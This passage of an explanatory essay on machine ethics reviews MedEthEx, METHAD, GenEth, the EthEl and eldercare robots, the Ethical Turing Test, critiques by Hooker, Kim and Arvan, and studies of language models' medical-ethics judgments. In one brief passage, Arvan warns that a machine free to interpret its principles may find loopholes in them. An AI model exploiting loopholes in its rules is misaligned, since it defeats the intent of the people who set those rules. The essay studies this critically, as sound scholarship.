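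A more basic limitation is that the answers came from one ethicist on the project and from *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book about surrogate decisions by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The researchers extrapolated from the book's discussion of similar cases and assumed that bioethicists would agree with the results. They did not ask a wider group of ethicists to judge the 18 cases.

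Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to this reliance on intuition. In later work on medication reminders, the Andersons used the same book and assumed that notifying a supervisor about a missed dose violates the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim found no justification for that assumption in the book beyond its authors' expert opinion. In their view, notification alone does not stop the patient from doing anything, so it leaves autonomy intact.

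Hooker and Kim also object to putting a number on autonomy. Suppose a company's false testimony sends a manager to prison and benefits 10,000 shareholders. They argue that the Andersons' method would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at -10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but only at -2 if there were one shareholder. This is a serious problem for a weighted sum, but less serious for MedEthEx, whose antibiotic clause lets a large enough difference in autonomy prevail whatever the other differences are. An ethicist would still have to supply a case showing that the manager's autonomy deserves this protection.

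### Later clinical advisors

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, know of only one earlier attempt to build an algorithmic advisor for clinical ethics, by the Andersons and Armen, which they say never got beyond an early prototype. They also consider the dilemma it addresses unusually easy, because the law already protects a competent patient's right to refuse treatment. This criticism is only partly fair, because MedEthEx never considers treating anyone by force, and the law does not determine whether a doctor should try again to persuade the patient.

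Their own advisor, METHAD, handles a wider range of cases, including consent by minors, advance directives and the withdrawal of treatment. It uses beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy, but leaves out justice because there is no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources. The user enters up to 20 facts about the case, such as the patient's capacity to decide and the likely gain in life expectancy. These feed into a network of 21 nodes and 54 connections. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the strengths of the connections, adds them up, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The network repeats this until its values settle, then gives a recommendation between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour).

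METHAD goes back to numerical weights, though in a more complicated arrangement than W.D.'s. A genetic algorithm finds the connection strengths. It starts with random sets of strengths, keeps those whose answers come closest to the ethicists', combines them, makes occasional random changes and repeats. Meier and colleagues rejected logical rules because they expected complex cases to require long, convoluted lists of rules, and because such rules allow only true or false where ethics committees need finer distinctions.

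They trained and tested METHAD on 69 cases, mostly from published casebooks. Where a book gave no answer, their institute's ethics team decided what a clinical ethics committee would probably recommend. METHAD's answers matched the ethicists' in 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of new cases. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman asks what should happen in the other 25%. Among the new cases, METHAD's answers matched 92% of the time on refusals of treatment, but only 60% of the time on futile treatment.

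At first, when a fully competent patient refused a very beneficial treatment, METHAD's scores for treating the patient anyway were 0.3 to 0.6 too high, because most of its training cases paired great benefits and low risks with a recommendation to treat. The team added more cases in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx needed only the antibiotic case to learn to accept such a refusal, because a single clause can make autonomy decisive regardless of anything else.

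ChatGPT had trouble with the same issue. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) discusses its 2023 response to a case about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section. ChatGPT treated overriding her wishes for her own sake as ethically equivalent to overriding them to protect the baby. Meier thinks an ideal advisor would combine METHAD's definite recommendations with a chatbot's ability to explain itself in words, but that humans should make the real decisions for now.

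More recent studies compare language models with each other or with doctors, without assuming that every case has an agreed answer. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave 60 short dilemmas to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairs of models gave the same yes-or-no answer 79% of the time. The researchers set no correct answers, so this figure measures agreement, not accuracy.

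Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 American doctors and 12 language models to choose between two medically reasonable options in each of 50 cases. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. The researchers chose cases where principles conflict and either answer is defensible, so this result does not show that doctors would disagree about MedEthEx's cases. But it suggests that learning from agreed answers would leave out many of the dilemmas on which doctors most need advice.

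Chandak and colleagues also return to a weighted sum, but they use it to describe choices, not recommend them. They label each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each of the four principles, then calculate the weights that best explain a group's or a model's choices. Autonomy accounted for 43.7% of the total weight for the doctors as a group, and between 6.1% and 12.8% for four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.

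These weights depend on the labels. When eight doctors relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels, and they mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same highest-ranked principle. Such disagreements would also affect MedEthEx. In the chemotherapy case, it recommends trying again if the doctor thinks refusing treatment will cause some harm, but accepting the refusal if the doctor counts the lost months only as a modest loss of benefit.

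## GenEth: finding the duties as well as the principle

MedEthEx only gives advice. The Andersons next used its duties to control a robot, EthEl (short for "ethical elder care"). *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a first version that reminds a patient to take medication and tells an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient refuses. The Andersons ran it on Nao, a small humanoid robot that can find the patient, bring the medication, hold a simple conversation and email the overseer. To their knowledge, no earlier robot had acted on an ethical principle.

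### EthEl and the medication reminder

The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could come from missing it and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit of the medication and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot uses these facts to work out, as time passes, how far each possible action satisfies or violates the duties to do good, prevent harm and respect the patient's autonomy. It reminds the patient once its principle ranks reminding above not reminding. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, because reminding too often or notifying too soon would violate the patient's autonomy.

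Suppose a dose is due at noon, and missing it could do serious harm by 8 p.m. If the harm builds steadily, the duty value for preventing harm might fall to -1 at 4 p.m. and -2 at 8 p.m. The robot could remind the patient earlier in the afternoon, but it would have no reason to email the doctor until about 4 p.m. If the medication only made the patient slightly more comfortable, the robot would never email the doctor.

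The learned principle is MedEthEx's rule for challenging a refusal, but the Andersons' wording omits the condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous. A robot that followed this wording literally would report a competent patient who refuses a vital drug on religious grounds, although MedEthEx would accept that refusal. Reporting a refusal is a milder step than trying to change the patient's mind, but the Andersons do not discuss the difference.

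They also imagine a day in the life of a more capable EthEl. When its battery is full, the robot goes round a care home offering help. It fetches a nurse for a resident in distress, delivers medication at 10 a.m., and returns to its charger when its battery is low and the residents are watching television. This robot needs a duty to maintain itself, which is not among the medical duties. Other kinds of machine would need other duties, which somebody would have to find.

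### What GenEth learns from an ethicist

W.D. and MedEthEx start with duties that philosophers had already listed, but the program in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) starts with none. It assumes only that the ethics of an action depends on certain features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and that there is a duty to minimise or maximise each feature.

An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and then enters cases. For each case, the ethicist says which action is right, which features matter, and how strongly each feature is present or absent. GenEth infers the duties from these answers. If a feature is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, there is a duty to maximise it. If it is absent from the right action or present in the wrong one, there is a duty to minimise it. The scale for each feature is only as wide as the cases so far have required.

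The program then uses ILP to learn clauses with minimum duty differences, as MedEthEx did. It also checks the cases for contradictions, which occur when two cases have identical duty values but the same action is judged right in one and wrong in the other. Either one of the ethicist's answers is mistaken, or the cases differ in a way that the values do not yet show. If the cases do differ, the ethicist can add a feature or widen a scale.

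### A dialogue about assisted driving

The Andersons illustrate the method with a car that can take control from its driver. They use six cases:

- Clear lane: there is an object ahead, and the driver moves into another lane, which is clear. The car should leave the driver in control.
- Weaving: the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane, with nothing ahead. The car should take control.
- Hospital: the driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital, which is set as the destination. The car should leave the driver in control.
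- Hay: a driver who is alone and cannot change lanes starts to brake for a bale of hay. A vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The car should take control.
- Speeding: the driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason. The car should take control.
- Pedestrian: there is a person ahead, the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake, and time is running out. The car should take control.

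The table gives the duty differences in favour of the right action.

| Case | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaving | 0 | +2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | 0 | 0 | +2 | -2 | +2 |
| Hay | +1 | 0 | -2 | 0 | +4 |
| Speeding | 0 | 0 | -2 | +4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | -2 | 0 | +2 |

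The dialogue goes as follows:

1. For the clear lane case, the ethicist names three features: preventing collision, staying in lane and autonomy. Each runs from -1 to +1. The two actions differ only on autonomy, so GenEth learns "autonomy at least -1".
2. In the weaving case, this rule gives the wrong answer. GenEth adds "lane at least -1" to the existing clause and creates a new clause, "lane at least 1".
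3. For the hospital case, the ethicist adds two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. The rule already gives the right answer, so it does not change.
4. The hay case needs no new features, but the ethicist widens the scales for collision and harm to run from -2 to +2. GenEth adds "harm at least -3" to the original clause and creates another, "collision at least 1".
5. The speeding and pedestrian cases produce the final principle.

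The hospital and speeding cases show why the extra features and wider scales are necessary. Suppose the ethicist had recorded only autonomy and speed, each from -1 to +1. In both cases, taking control would score -1 on autonomy and +1 on speed, and leaving the driver in control would score the reverse. The two cases would look identical, yet the right answers are opposite. The published cases make two changes, either of which would remove the contradiction. They add a feature, since a delay might harm the passenger on the way to hospital, and they widen the speed scale, since the other driver is *far* over the limit.

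Under the final principle, an action is preferable if its duty differences satisfy any one of these clauses:

- staying in lane at least 1
- preventing collision at least 1
- preventing harm at least 1
- speed limit at least 1, and preventing harm at least -1
- staying in lane, autonomy, speed limit and preventing harm all at least -1

The Andersons acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and a gap is easy to find. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car would steer back. Taking control satisfies the principle's first clause because it is better for staying in the lane, but leaving the driver in control satisfies the third because it is better for preventing harm. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. GenEth would correct the lane clause if someone entered this case, but they would have to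 think of it before it happened on the road.

### The Ethical Turing Test

In the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, ethicists answer multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, and the researchers count how often their answers match the program's. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether a person could tell its conversation from a human's, but the program in the Andersons' test does not pose as a human.

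The test had 28 questions about medication reminders, whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were training cases. The new questions on driving were about a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver who brakes for a bale of hay with no vehicle close behind.

Five ethicists took the test, including the one who worked on the project. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. The project's ethicist agreed every time. The other four disagreed with three, three, four and seven of the program's answers, so together they agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

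Anderson and Anderson conclude that there was a consensus because a majority of the five sided with the program on every question. But on six questions, that majority depended on their own ethicist. The 17 disagreements were spread over 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions must have had two each. On those six, the four outside ethicists were evenly split.

Most of the disagreement concerned refusals of treatment, the subject of MedEthEx. The Andersons found clearer agreement on the other three subjects. They consider refusals of treatment a sensitive area where people would be less likely to use an autonomous machine. They expect to improve the overall result by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features. Rewording could remove misunderstandings, but it could also raise agreement by telling the ethicists which considerations to use.

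Each dilemma has two possible actions, so guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The 88% is well above that, but it includes agreement on training cases, which shows that other ethicists accept the answers the program was given. Only the remaining 40% of the questions test whether the program can extend those answers to new cases.

The percentage also counts all errors equally. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, objects that a machine could agree with people 99% of the time and still be unacceptable if the other 1% were horrifying. He adds that high agreement is unsurprising when the cases are so simple. The question of slight speeding suggests that people can disagree even about simple cases. If slight speeding counts as 1 on the scale, the car should take control under the fourth clause, yet Arvan thinks many people see nothing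 wrong with driving five miles an hour over the limit when nobody is at risk.

### The eldercare robot

The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz used GenEth to develop a principle for a more capable eldercare robot, which they built in simulated and physical versions. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes this work, and *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains how the robot works. The robot reduces its situation to ten true-or-false facts, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, learned from an ethicist's examples, turns these facts into duty values for six possible actions. The robot then sorts the actions using a learned principle of ten clauses and performs the top one.

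The robot weighs seven duties, including keeping commitments, staying ready for use and preventing the patient from being immobile for too long. Slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show a case where a reminder is apparently due. Reminding the patient scores +1 on keeping commitments and every other action scores -1, so the robot reminds the patient.

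Liao and colleagues give the values for a later stage, when the patient has refused. The table omits two duties that no action affects here.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | -1 | -2 |
| Seek task | 0 | -1 | -1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | +1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
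| Remind | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |

The actions are in the robot's order of preference. It warns the patient that it will notify the overseer if the refusal continues. Warning ranks above notifying because it intrudes less on the patient's autonomy and the two are otherwise equal. Both rank above looking for another task because one clause of the principle puts preventing harm first, provided the other duties do not suffer too much.

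This principle can also contradict itself. When the battery is low, charging scores +2 on readiness. One clause then ranks charging above seeking a task because it is better by 3 on readiness, while another ranks seeking a task above charging because it is better by 2 on doing good. Liao and colleagues say neither action is preferable in such a conflict. The conflict doesn't affect the choice of action here, since warning the patient ranks above both.

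The Andersons had wanted explicit principles partly so that machines could justify what they do, but the robot could not explain its choices. Liao and colleagues make this possible by treating an action's duty values as an argument for performing it. Another action can defeat that argument if a clause ranks the other action higher. The robot could then explain that it did not charge its battery because warning the patient would do more to prevent harm.

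### Hooker and Kim on intuition and autonomy

Hooker and Kim agree with the Andersons that machines should follow principles, but object to learning them from ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and say that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. They also think it strange to build autonomous machines to avoid human error and then rely on human intuition for the machines' ethics.

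In their 2011 chapter, the Andersons had defended ethicists' judgment as an expertise that comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Hooker and Kim's evidence against this is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the survey they cite is about whether ethicists act on their beliefs and does not test their intuitions about cases. A doctor who smokes may still be right about the dangers of smoking. But the Andersons' reply does not show that ethicists are reliable either, and their test could not, because it used ethicists' answers as the standard.

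Hooker and Kim propose deriving rules from consistency instead. People act for reasons, and a reason that justifies an action for one person must justify it for everyone in the same position. A shopper might steal a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and nobody could get away with it, so the shopper's reasons would no longer hold.

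They define a violation of autonomy as interference with what another person coherently plans to do, so they do not count a report to a supervisor as one. If autonomy is not at stake and the medication would do some good, the remaining duty favours notifying the supervisor. They then consider a version in which the patient loses certain privileges after a report. The care home may still have the robot report missed doses if patients have agreed to this beforehand, understood the consequences and had a realistic alternative.

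This account of consent is more precise than a score from -2 to +2. An ethicist could add consent to GenEth as a feature, but nothing in the method would prompt the ethicist to do so until two cases conflicted. Hooker and Kim's approach also relies on people, since a programmer must identify the real reasons for an action and judge what would happen if everyone acted on them, and people can disagree about both.

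Liao and colleagues question the transparency claimed for such logical systems. They argue that a chain of deductions may be clear to some people but will always be opaque to others, and that arguments for and against each action may explain more. Their argument does not answer the objections about intuition and autonomy. In later work, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish what people happen to value from principles they can reasonably defend, and say that we learn about the two in different ways. A program trained on ethicists' answers learns what those ethicists judge to be right, and their agreement is a good guide to ethics only to the extent that they have good reasons for it.

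### Arvan on inflexible principles

Arvan argues that any attempt to give a machine moral principles faces three problems. If the machine interprets words like "harm" strictly, it will act mechanically and sometimes monstrously. If it is free to interpret them, it may find loopholes. If it learns from human behaviour, it will copy human wrongdoing. He thinks GenEth has the first problem.

Arvan's main example involves two families who are friends, driving side by side. The first family's car brakes, and a distracted driver behind is about to hit it and cause a pile-up that could kill six people. The first family's car could prevent this by steering into the second family's car, killing three children. He says GenEth would almost certainly do so, ignoring the friendship between the families and the other driver's negligence.

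The published principle does not support this prediction. Steering into the other car means leaving the lane, so letting the driver keep control satisfies the first clause. Taking control may satisfy the clause on collisions or harm. As with the child in the road, the principle would favour both actions. This is a worrying result in an emergency, but it comes from having too few training cases.

Arvan's stronger example is a driver who deliberately leaves the lane to check for a mechanical fault. GenEth would represent this case the same way as the weaving case, so the car would take control. An ethicist who thought this wrong could add the example as a training case, and the resulting contradiction would require a new feature. GenEth's principles are therefore less fixed than Arvan suggests. But the revision happens during training, and the car would still need some way to detect why the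 driver had left the lane. Arvan also doubts that anyone could complete the list of exceptions, because people disagree about whether friendship or negligence should count.

He proposes building machines that imagine possible futures from different people's points of view, as he thinks humans do, and that keep to interpretations the moral community has negotiated. The meaning of "harm" could then change with public debate. But this approach would lose much of what the Andersons wanted from a stated principle, which people can inspect before the machine acts.

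### Whether ethicists agree

Both objections raise the question of how often ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, accept that ethicists sometimes disagree, but expect agreement in the areas where autonomous machines are likely to operate. They argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

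The claim is plausible for many everyday tasks. A person may have a right to be rude or put their own interests first, but few people would defend building those habits into a care robot. The Ethical Turing Test offers some support, since the most disputed subject was a health worker's treatment of a patient. But the subjects also differed in difficulty, and five ethicists are too few to tell which difference explains the disagreement. Arvan's crash also concerns how a machine should treat people, and it is as divisive as any dilemma between humans.

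The Andersons say machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) they recommend keeping humans in the loop. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. Ben Byford makes a related point about self-driving cars, which may have to act before a passenger could respond. The Andersons' rule suits a medication reminder, which can email a doctor and wait. For a car, the rule would mean settling the disputed cases in advance or keeping the car off roads where they might arise.

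GenEth can at least help to find the source of a disagreement. Anderson and Anderson say it can show whether ethicists are considering different features, judging the same features to be present to different degrees, or giving them different importance. Two ethicists who disagree about the hospital case might find that one of them doubts the passenger is in danger. More facts could settle that dispute, but would not settle a dispute about how much danger justifies speeding.
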